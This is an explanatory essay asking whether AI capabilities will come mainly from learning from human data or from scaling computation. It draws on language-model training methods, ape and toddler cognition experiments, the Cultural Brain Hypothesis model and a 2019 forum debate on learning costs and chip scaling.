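# Learning from people or scaling up computation: which will supply AI's capabilities?

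## What are the two channels, and what would it mean for one to dominate?

An AI system can gain ability by learning from what people have written, said and done. It can also gain ability when its developers use more computation, by building a larger network, running more rounds of trial and error, or letting the system reason longer before each answer. Nearly every strong system today has had plenty of both. Researchers disagree about which will supply the abilities systems still lack.

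The framing in terms of channels goes back to a 2019 online forum discussion about a theory of human evolution. The theory holds that people owe their success to cumulative culture, a stock of knowledge built over generations that no single member of the group could have worked out alone. The discussion turned to whether AI systems would need to learn from others in the same way. One participant replied by comparing the relative efficiency of a "social learning channel" and a "scaled up GPUs channel". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train most AI systems. Social learning works only through inputs and outputs, which for humans means language and behaviour, while more chips let a developer work directly on a system's internal representations. The participant therefore expected social learning to matter little for AI, partly on grounds of cost, unless the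 systems used it to learn from humans.

Language models fall within that exception, so the comparison is still open. Here the social channel means learning from what people say, write and do, which is all the learner can observe of them. The compute channel means gaining ability by applying more computation to a system's own internal representations, including its own trials and reasoning. A chess student who replays a grandmaster's games is using the social channel. The student sees the moves and perhaps some commentary, but never the state of the grandmaster's brain. A student who plays ten thousand practice games alone is doing individual learning, which the evolutionary literature calls asocial learning. A machine that does the same is using the compute channel.

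### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, drawn from a list fixed in advance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a list of 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest, so the smallest splits the same sentence into more tokens.

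The model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them, and they fill 758 gigabytes. The network uses its weights to turn text into other numbers, called activations, which differ for every input. Weights and activations together are the internal representations in the 2019 argument.

Pretraining starts from random weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t) over all positions t in a text, where P(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model gave to the actual token x_t given the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the negative of this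 logarithm. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1 for that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. Over trillions of tokens, the easiest way to keep the penalty low is to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. The result is called a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a base model is generally not yet fit for specific, practical uses.

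Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded actions, usually those of people. Ramanauskas, Schulhoff and colleagues published a typical dataset for the video game Minecraft. It contains 26 million pairs of a screen image and the action the player took, from nearly 14,000 videos of people doing tasks such as building and photographing a waterfall. For language models, imitation learning takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but counts only the tokens of the answer. In that sense, pretraining is also imitation learning, from the text people have put on the web.

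In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a reward based on how well it went, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The K2-Horizon developers let their model act in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and scored the outcome.

In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from human taste. As *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it, developers first train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and that model then scores the language model's output. A verifiable reward, by contrast, is one that a program can compute, for instance by running code against its unit tests. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose verifiable rewards because every task in their collection had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have swamped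 the training signal.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, typically a small student on a large teacher. It can take very little compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the report on Qwen3, a family of open models, in which distillation brought a student to 74.4% on a 2024 American mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 GPU hours for RL.

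### Why training stages do not divide neatly

A useful test of which channel dominates is to ask where the information that improved the system came from, and who or what decided that it was an improvement. Broader tests would settle the question by definition, because computation does the arithmetic at every stage, and people built the machines and chose what to train them for. Counting all arithmetic would always make the compute channel dominant, just as counting any human influence would always make the social channel dominant.

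In pretraining, a model uses computation to learn from content that comes mostly from people, though less of it is purely human than before. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that a model produced them, often by rewriting or extending human text. They include worked solutions, dialogues and planning exercises. For comparison, the largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the others on 22 trillion. A synthetic textbook page carries human knowledge, but producing it also takes computation.

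RL has the opposite mixture. The model generates its own attempts, but the K2-Horizon developers built the environments and scoring and chose the five domains in which the flagship practised: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following, which included knowing when to abstain. Their pipelines now generate some of the practice tasks, so for those tasks the human contribution is writing the software.

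| Training stage | Source of the information | Who or what judges success | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that people wrote, plus synthetic text | The token that really came next | How much good text exists, and what people put into it |
| Supervised fine-tuning and other imitation | Demonstrations by people or by a stronger model | Closeness to the demonstration | The demonstrator's skill |
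| RL from human feedback | The model's own answers, and people's preferences among answers | A reward model that stands in for human raters | What raters can recognise as good |
| RL with verifiable rewards | The model's own attempts, at tasks that people usually chose | A program, usually one that people wrote | Which tasks a program can check, and which successes the model ever hits on |
| Distillation | Another model's outputs | Closeness to the teacher | Largely the teacher's ability |

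The rows also affect one another. Between pretraining and RL, many developers now insert mid-training, which is more next-token prediction on more carefully chosen material, heavy in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models and failed entirely on Llama models. It attributes the difference to Qwen's earlier training rather than to size or architecture. That training had included a lot of worked reasoning, so the model already sometimes checked and corrected itself, and RL could strengthen that habit. A gain that appears during RL may therefore depend heavily on text the model was trained on months earlier.

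Records of trial and error can also become training data, which a later model imitates exactly as it would imitate a person. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) added records of attempts from its own RL runs to the base model's training data, along with tool-use records converted from ordinary text. Base models with such data in pretraining then trained more stably under RL and reached a higher level than base models without it.

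One method is hard to assign to either channel. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), the model reads the beginning of a passage of pretraining text, writes out its own reasoning, and then predicts how the passage continues. RL strengthens the reasoning that leads to good predictions. That reasoning comes from the model's own trials, but the correct continuation is whatever the human author wrote next.

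David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, favor machine experience about as strongly as anyone in the field, but they acknowledge that it overlaps with human data. In a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they note that the two are not exact opposites. For example, a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes its dealings with humans.

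### Three meanings of "dominate"

Much of the disagreement about the two channels comes from people meaning different things by "dominate". A channel can dominate by supplying most of what a system knows, by giving the larger gain for the next unit of spending, or by setting the limit on what the system can ever do.

In published figures for open models, the social channel accounts for much the larger share of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the stages after that, and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training, which covers everything that follows, such as fine-tuning and RL. At four bytes a token, that makes 32 terabytes for pretraining and 150 gigabytes for post-training, which is about a third of one per cent of the total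 for all stages. Training time is less lopsided. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining, including mid-training, and about 9 days of post-training, only part of which was RL. Volume is a crude proxy for knowledge, because web pages repeat a lot of the same material and a count of stored text leaves out whatever a model learned from attempts that nobody stored.

One channel can supply the larger share of capability while the other yields more at the margin. In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RL with verifiable rewards the new major training stage of 2025. He wrote that it offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up" computation that laboratories had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while RL runs got much longer. This is a well-placed observer's judgement of how laboratories spent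 their money, not a measurement. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) agrees that RL with verifiable rewards drove the year's development, but still calls pretraining the required foundation for everything. Karpathy's claim is about the margin and Raschka's claim about pretraining is about share, so the two are compatible.

They would be hard to reconcile only if the channels' contributions added up, and the OctoThinker result suggests that the contributions partly multiply, as length and width do in the area of a field. Nobody can say whether the length or the width contributed more to the area, but if the field is a mile long and ten yards wide, an extra yard of width adds far more area than an extra yard of length. Laboratories had spent for years on text, so RL may have been the short side. If so, its high return in 2025 is a poor guide to its return once laboratories have spent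 as much on it as on pretraining. The two channels also differ sharply in how much a model learns from each unit of computation.

Either channel could also plausibly limit AI's capabilities. Silver and Sutton argue that human judges impose a limit. When people rate an agent's actions without waiting to see the consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies whose value the raters don't recognise. They want rewards from the environment instead, such as exam results, error rates or the measured strength of a material. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on RL, argues that the other channel is limited by what the model brings to its own practice. It calls RL "a sculptor, not a source" because RL cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

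The sculptor remark can be explained using the pass rate, which is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the pass rate is one in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success that training can use. No number of attempts will produce a success if the pass rate is zero. Whether practice on easier tasks can raise a pass rate above zero is an empirical question.

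The three answers differ for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the system, which works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof was first trained on around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. It practiced on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean (Nature Asia, 2025). In 2024, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of a silver medal.

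The compute channel supplied a hundred million proofs, a thousand times as many as people did. But the definitions, the formal language and the first examples of proofs came from mathematicians, and the later proofs are built out of them. The social channel therefore has the better claim to the larger share, at least if share is measured by concepts rather than by the number of proofs. The compute channel clearly adds more at the margin, because mathematicians would take years to write another hundred thousand proofs, and RL had already produced a thousand times that many.

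The ceiling is harder to assign to one channel. The checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no human rater would have thought promising, so the limit that Silver and Sutton describe applies only outside Lean. A checker can certify that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Nature Asia also reports that the researchers noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. The ceiling therefore depends on the compute channel for competition problems, but for mathematics as a whole it may still depend on people, who decide which questions to ask and how to state them.

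## How much of human ability comes from other people?

The 2019 exchange about AI began with a theory about people, so it matters how well the theory fits them. Adult humans can do many things that no chimpanzee can, but they have also had years of instruction. Psychologists have tested small children alongside apes to separate the abilities people are born with from those that others teach them.

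### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two explanations of human cleverness in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, children should beat apes by a similar margin at every sort of task. If humans instead have a special gift for learning from others, very young children should be well ahead on social tasks and roughly level with apes on the rest.

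The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a reward after someone moved its container. Six were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
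|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The overall social score is the average of the three rows beneath it, so copying makes up a third of the score, even though each participant had only three attempts at it. Without the copying row, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. The study therefore mostly shows a difference in copying, and only secondarily one in general social skill. This still fits the theory, which depends on copying.

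The tie on physical tasks is less certain. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which pushes the physical scores closer together. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. The tests may therefore not be sensitive enough to detect a difference between chimpanzees and toddlers.

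Cumulative culture requires somebody to build on what they copied. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues designed a puzzle box to test for this. Pushing a door aside released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children. The researchers gave the box to whole groups, so that anyone could watch, help or steal.

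After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. In four other groups, the researchers trained one female to work all three stages, but her companions did little better. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

The children worked on the box together. They gave one another spoken instructions 23 times and gave away stickers 215 times, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly matched what others did. Of the 11 without such support, seven never got past the door and none reached the dial. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity drive cumulative culture.

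That conclusion needed a control group. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) provided one in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. They tested 35 children of similar age one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each, and found that children can reach the last stage alone. The unsupported children in the original groups may have been uninterested, or unable to get near the box. So the original experiment shows how knowledge spreads among children, but the solution was not beyond a single child.

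Chimpanzees are also less limited than the puzzle box suggests. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner doubted that children would have been so easy-going if the reward had been candy. She also thought the data didn't show that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture at all. More recently, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) showed that chimpanzees can learn a skill from others that they had failed to invent themselves. The difference between humans and chimpanzees looks more like a large difference of degree than an ability that one species has and the other lacks.

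### Stranded explorers and lost tools

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich examines what happened to capable adults who lacked the knowledge people need to survive in a desert or on sea ice.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began grinding and eating it too. They ate plenty of it but still wasted away. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that limits the enzyme's effect, but the explorers had copied only part of the method. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

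In 1846, ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition near King William Island. All 129 men eventually died in a region where Inuit families had raised children for centuries. The Inuit knew how to find a seal's breathing hole, make a harpoon from bone and antler, sew caribou skins into warm clothing and melt drinking water over a lamp burning seal fat. Franklin's men were capable and worked hard, but they had only a few years to reinvent techniques that had taken many generations to develop.

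Franklin's case is an imperfect test, because the crews suffered from disease and the island could hardly have fed so many newcomers at once. Roald Amundsen wintered twice on the same island from 1903 with a handful of men, and he learned about clothing and sledges from the Inuit. His party was also smaller and better prepared than Franklin's, so this teaching doesn't fully explain its success.

If people learn most of their skills from others in their community, a community should also be able to lose those skills. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of northwest Greenland and killed many of the older people. The survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fish spears. All three would still have been useful, but nobody reinvented them over the next four decades. The group started making them again only after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how.

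Henrich makes a similar argument about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Its people gave up bone tools and fishing, which Henrich attributes to their small population. Each learner copies imperfectly, and a small group has fewer exceptional learners to make up for the losses. This case is much more contested. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, and Henrich and several co-authors published a rebuttal. The Greenland case doesn't depend on this dispute, because the skills there were lost along with the people who had them.

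### Reasoning or inheritance?

These cases show that a clever adult cannot rebuild a way of life in a few years, but they don't show how that way of life came about. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a serious rival account in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), which takes its title from a phrase of John Tooby and Irven DeVore. He argues that humans succeeded by reasoning about cause and effect. A plant evolves a poison over many generations, but a person can work out how to remove it within a lifetime, before the plant can evolve a new defense. Other people still have a large role in his account, because language lets one person's discovery benefit many and cooperation makes it worth sharing. But the discoveries come from individual minds, and people who only copied each other would have nothing to pass on.

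Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich replied in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). They accept that people reason better than other animals, but think human reasoning is nowhere near good enough to account for what people know. In their view, most improvements are small, many are accidents, and learners preserve the good ones by copying whoever seems most successful, so nobody has to understand why a technique works.

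The best examples of abilities that come from other people are techniques whose purpose is hard to see. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days to remove cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves cyanide that can do harm over years. A cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless would slowly poison her family, so trusting tradition works better here than reasoning.

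Maxime Derex and colleagues reproduced the effect in a laboratory in 2019. Participants adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person saw the last attempts of the person before. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of the physics did not improve. The problem was small, though, with only a few weights to move. Participants could improve the wheel they were given by trial and error, but they could not have come up with the idea of a wheel that way.

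Boyd and his co-authors make the stronger case about individuals. A competent forager learned almost everything from other people, and the explorers' fate shows how little of that knowledge newcomers can work out for themselves. Pinker's point still holds for the population as a whole, since someone had to discover each piece of knowledge first. It is hard to tell how many of those discoveries came from insight and how many from lucky accidents, because foragers left no record of their failed attempts.

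Learning from others and learning alone may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in zoos. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as one would expect if selection for learning from others also improves learning alone, although two species make a very small sample.

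Social and individual contributions are harder to separate in humans, because culture has shaped every group available for comparison. The toddlers in the ape study had been using language for about a year, and their genes came from ancestors who had depended on tools and teaching for many thousands of generations. Older children and adults reason with number words, maps and methods that others taught them, so even the discoveries they make alone draw on other people's knowledge. To remove that influence, an experimenter would have to raise children without any culture, and those children would still have genes that culture had helped to select. The evidence can therefore show that people depend on one another's knowledge, but it can't establish what percentage of human ability comes from other people.

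### A model of brains and culture evolving together

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, used a simulation to find out when natural selection favours learning from others. This let them start with creatures that have no culture, which no experimenter can do. They propose that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal gets it alone or from others.

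The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. It also inherits a tendency to learn socially, a tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and some ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adult. At first, everyone has a tiny brain, knows nothing and learns alone. The program then repeats four steps for 200,000 generations, or roughly five to six million years of human evolution.

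In the first step, birth, groups with more knowledge can support more members. Within a group, a parent's chance of having offspring depends on how its knowledge, a, compares with the group average, A, through the weight 1/(1 + e^(−φ(a − A))). Here φ sets the reproductive skew. If φ is zero, everyone has the same chance, and if φ is large, the most knowledgeable have nearly all the offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's traits with occasional mutations.

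The young then learn, either alone or by copying a parent. Learning alone yields ζb units of knowledge on average, where ζ measures how effective individual learning is. Copying a parent yields τa units on average, where a is the parent's knowledge and τ is the fidelity of transmission. Suppose b is 50, ζ is 0.5 and τ is 0.9. Learning alone then yields 25 units. Copying a parent who knows 40 yields 36, but copying one who knows 10 yields only 9, so copying is better only when the parent knows enough. In a second round, which represents a long childhood, individuals may learn alone again or copy a knowledgeable adult who is not their parent, and they keep the result only if it is an improvement.

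Each individual then has a 10% chance of moving to another group, taking its knowledge along. The last step is selection. An individual with no knowledge dies before reproducing with probability b²/10,000, where b is its brain size. Without knowledge, doubling brain size from 25 to 50 therefore raises the risk from about 6% to 25%, and at size 100 death is certain. Knowledge lowers the risk by an amount that depends on λ, the richness of the environment. The 2019 participant thought the assumption that risk rises steeply with brain size did not carry over to AI.

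Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a population as having cumulative culture when an average member, learning alone, would have had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge. Most simulated species never got there and went on learning mainly by themselves. Four conditions made the transition likely:

- Transmission has to be faithful. If social learning was already common, a τ above about 0.85 was enough under a wide range of settings, but populations that began as individual learners needed a τ close to 1. Small losses compound: with no improvements along the way, ten rounds of copying at 0.85 preserve about 20% of the original knowledge, and ten rounds at 0.99 preserve about 90%.
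- There has to be some individual learning to start from. When the simulation began with social learners who knew nothing, individual learners quickly took over, and copying returned only once they had produced something to copy. If individual learning was too effective, though, copying struggled to get established.
- The environment has to be rich, in the sense that a little knowledge greatly improves survival. Otherwise large brains never pay for themselves.
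- Reproductive skew has to be low. Strong competition quickly favours big-brained individual learners and removes the variation from which social learning could evolve, and many such populations died out. Some competition is still necessary, and the transition was likeliest at a φ of about 0.01, more so than at zero or 0.05.

Once all four held, the process could reinforce itself. More knowledge supported larger groups, and larger groups had more knowledge to learn from, which favoured bigger brains and longer learning. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with a separate model.

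The simulated species resemble real ones in some respects. Brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72 among simulated species that relied mostly on social learning, compared with 0.42 among individual learners. In field data on primates, the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61. The match is poorer for brain size and length of childhood, which had a correlation of 0.17 among the simulated social learners and 0.61 among primates. Biologists already knew the primate correlations when the researchers built the model, so the agreement is more a consistency check than a prediction.

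The model also can't settle the dispute with Pinker, because it assumes much of what is in dispute. It treats knowledge as a single quantity that is copied with random errors, so learners sometimes end up with more than their teachers by luck, and later learners choose to copy them. This is the process Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe, and the simulation shows that it could work. But the simulation can't represent an insight that combines two ideas. It also holds fidelity and reproductive skew fixed, although human cultures have changed both, through schooling and marriage customs, for example.

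The same model allows for large brains without social learning, and a letter from Muthukrishna's research group in Inference (2021) suggests that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish may have evolved this way. Many live alone for a year or two and die soon after breeding, so their young have no parent to copy. Some hatch as miniature adults. Yet they use tools, solve problems and deceive rivals. A male cuttlefish can court a female with one side of his body while making the other side look female to mislead a rival. There is very little uncontroversial evidence that any of these animals learn from one another.

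The model implies that species on this path should mature quickly, because a long childhood is less useful with nobody to learn from. When the letter appeared, the data to test this in octopuses and their relatives were still being assembled. African mole-rats offer another test, because their species live in similar habitats but range from solitary to intensely social. The solitary species have larger brains, which fits the individual-learning path, but according to the letter, no known study had checked whether they also grow up faster.

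## Do the reasons people learn from one another apply to AI?

People learn from one another partly because childbirth limits the size of their brains and their lives are short. AI systems don't have these limits, so they may not need other learners for the same reasons. The 2019 exchange about cultural evolution and AI centered on how much this difference matters.

A forum member opened the discussion with an essay on the Cultural Brain Hypothesis. In simulations of the hypothesis, species that learned moderately well alone could go on to accumulate knowledge by copying. The author thought AI might develop in the same order. Developers would first build systems that learn well enough alone, then push their abilities much further by having them learn from previous systems. The author also considered the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that people build their skill at social learning out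 of general abilities such as attention and working memory. The author argued that, on both views, weak individual learning was holding AI back and progress would become very fast once developers overcame this weakness.

Language models have since developed in nearly the opposite order. Developers first trained them on what people had written, and only later had them practise at length through RL. In the simulation, copying fails at the start if nobody has discovered anything worth copying. AI developers never had that problem because libraries and the web were already full of human writing to learn from.

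Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, replied that AI might not need social learning. In his reading of the model, people need it because a brain's demands on the body grow faster than its size, and because individuals die and their knowledge has to pass to someone else. He thought the cost of an AI system rises roughly in line with its size, and that an AI need not age or die. He therefore expected developers to do better by concentrating on individual learning.

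### The price of a hundred discoveries

Shah supported this with a short calculation. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 useful things to discover, and each takes one unit of learning. A learner's size is the number of units it takes on, and its penalty is its size raised to the power a. When a is 1, doubling the learner's size doubles the penalty. When a is 2, doubling the size quadruples the penalty, which is how the risk of death grows with brain size in the simulation.

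A single learner of size 100 can make all 100 discoveries, which takes 100^a units of resources. Alternatively, 100 small learners can each make one discovery and copy the other 99. Each needs one unit of size for its discovery and one for copying, so each has size 2 and the whole population takes 100 × 2^a units of resources.

| Value of a | Cost of one large learner | Cost of 100 small learners |
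|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 100 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 158 | 214 |
| 1.18 | 229 | 227 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 283 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 10,000 | 400 |

The population and the single learner need equal effort when 50^a = 100, so a = ln 100 / ln 50, or about 1.18. If effort grows quadratically (a = 2), the population needs a twenty-fifth of the single learner's effort. If it grows linearly (a = 1), both need 100 units for the discoveries, and the population needs another 100 for copying. The single learner has nothing to copy because it made all the discoveries itself.

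The essay's author replied that social learning would become much more useful if developers were short of hardware. Shah answered that a shortage raises the price of every unit of learning by the same factor. If each unit costs ten times as much, the linear totals become 1,000 and 2,000, and the single learner is still cheaper.

When the resources needed grow with the square of a learner's size, the population's advantage depends heavily on copying being easy. Allowing one unit for copying 99 discoveries assumes that copying a discovery takes about a hundredth of the effort of making it. If copying takes c units per discovery instead, each member has size 1 + 99c, and the population needs 100(1 + 99c)² in resources. That is less than 10,000 only when 1 + 99c is below 10, which means c must be below about 0.09. Much of what people teach one another probably meets this condition. For example,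 a student can learn calculus in about a year, though mathematicians took generations to develop it.

The break-even point also depends on how much there is to know. With 10,000 discoveries to make, and copying still taking a hundredth of the effort of discovering, a population wins only if a is at least about 2, because every member spends nearly all its effort on copying. Human communities avoid this by specialising. If only one of the hundred members has to gather all the discoveries, the quadratic cost is 99 + (1 + 99c)², and the population wins unless copying takes almost as much effort as discovery.

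Some of Shah's simplifications favour the population. He assumed that 100 learners make 100 different discoveries, but if each found one of them at random, together they would find only about 63. He also left out the brain capacity needed to store copied knowledge. In the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, knowledge cannot exceed brain size, so an individual who knows 100 things needs a brain of size 100 however it learned them. The calculation therefore explains why dividing up the work of discovery can help, but not why people evolved brains large enough to hold the results. Correcting either simplification would strengthen his conclusion about AI, because a single learner doesn't duplicate its own discoveries and has to store them only once.

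### Why people are an exception

This reasoning applies to AI systems that teach one another, but the result is different when the teachers are people. Suppose people have already made 90 of the 100 discoveries, and an AI system's effort is linear in the number of discoveries it copies or makes. If making a discovery takes one unit of effort and copying one takes c, the system can copy those 90 and make the other ten itself with 90c + 10 units. That comes to 10.9 units instead of 100 if copying takes a hundredth of the effort of discovering, and 55 even if it takes half. Copying saves effort here because people have already made the discoveries, whereas a population of AI systems has to make its own.

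Shah accepted this exception. In a later discussion he wrote that he expected AI to need social learning in practice, because that is how a system could use the knowledge people have built up. But he had also argued in 2019 that learning from people "only gets you to human-level AI". He thought that anyone who predicts a rapid rise beyond that level has to explain how AI learns independently of people, and that the linear calculation applies again to that learning.

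"Human-level" could mean the level of one person or of everyone together. Nobody has mastered more than a small fraction of what people have written, so a system that copied all 90 discoveries would know far more than any individual, but it would still have to make the last ten itself.

Real discoveries build on one another, but the calculation fixes the amount of work needed for each of those ten. A physicist who has learned calculus can work out things that a physicist without it might never find. If knowing the first 90 things cuts the work for each further discovery from one unit to a fifth of a unit, the last ten take 2 units instead of 10. The OctoThinker experiment gives some support for this, since earlier training on worked reasoning made later RL more effective. Human text can therefore keep helping a system after it has overtaken the people who wrote it, even though the system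 makes the new discoveries itself.

### Do AI costs rise in line with size?

Another participant objected that the computing resources an AI model needs do not grow linearly with its size. A model too large for one chip has to run on several, and in 2019 this could waste much of their capacity. Each layer of a network works on the output of the one before. Google's *Introducing GPipe, an Open Source Library for Efficiently Training Large-scale Neural Network* (2019) explained that if developers simply put different layers on different chips, only one chip may be active at a time. Doubling the network then doubles both the number of chips and the time they take, so the chip-hours quadruple, which is the same quadratic growth as for brains.

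GPipe, the software Google released, divides each batch of training examples into smaller pieces and passes them from chip to chip. With eight chips and 32 pieces, the last chip finishes the last piece after 39 steps. Each chip works for 32 of those steps, or 82% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the chips work one at a time. The objector knew about GPipe but pointed out that its developers had tried it on only eight chips, and thought communication between chips would be the next bottleneck.

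Developers now train models on thousands of chips, and adding more reduces efficiency surprisingly little. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open language models for Portuguese, gives a modest example. Training a model with 7 billion weights was 13.96 times faster on 256 chips than on 16, when the ideal would be 16 times faster.

*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes much larger runs with a model called Internal-2T. In one test, where the amount of text in each training step grew with the number of chips, tripling the chips to 12,288 gave 2.95 times as much useful arithmetic per second. In a harder test, where the amount of text per step stayed fixed, doubling the chips to 12,288 gave 1.84 times as much.

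These results imply values for a. If a developer needs three times the chips to get 2.95 times the work, then a is ln 3 / ln 2.95, or about 1.02.

| Test | Number of chips | Gain in useful work | Implied value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 16 to 256 (16 times) | 13.96 times | 1.05 |
| *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, more text per step | 4,096 to 12,288 (3 times) | 2.95 times | 1.02 |
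| *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, fixed text per step | 6,144 to 12,288 (2 times) | 1.84 times | 1.14 |

All three values are much closer to the linear case than to the quadratic one. They are also below 1.18, although that threshold applies only to the example with 100 discoveries and very cheap copying. On this evidence, developers have little reason to split discovery among many AI systems just to save on hardware.

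Large clusters still waste most of their theoretical capacity. Developers measure this by utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports an average of 32.9% on clusters of 128 to 12,288 chips, and claims that the system can scale past ten thousand chips without losing performance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining, or 18% including the slow period after each restart.

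But utilisation can be equally low at every cluster size. A developer who gets 21% at every size pays nearly five times as much for each unit of learning as they would at full utilisation. Like the hardware shortage in Shah's reply, this raises prices uniformly, so it doesn't change which option is cheaper.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Internal-2T's developers used added chips to run more copies of the same model, each on different text. Their tests therefore measure the cost of training a model faster or on more text, but Shah's claim was about making the learner larger.

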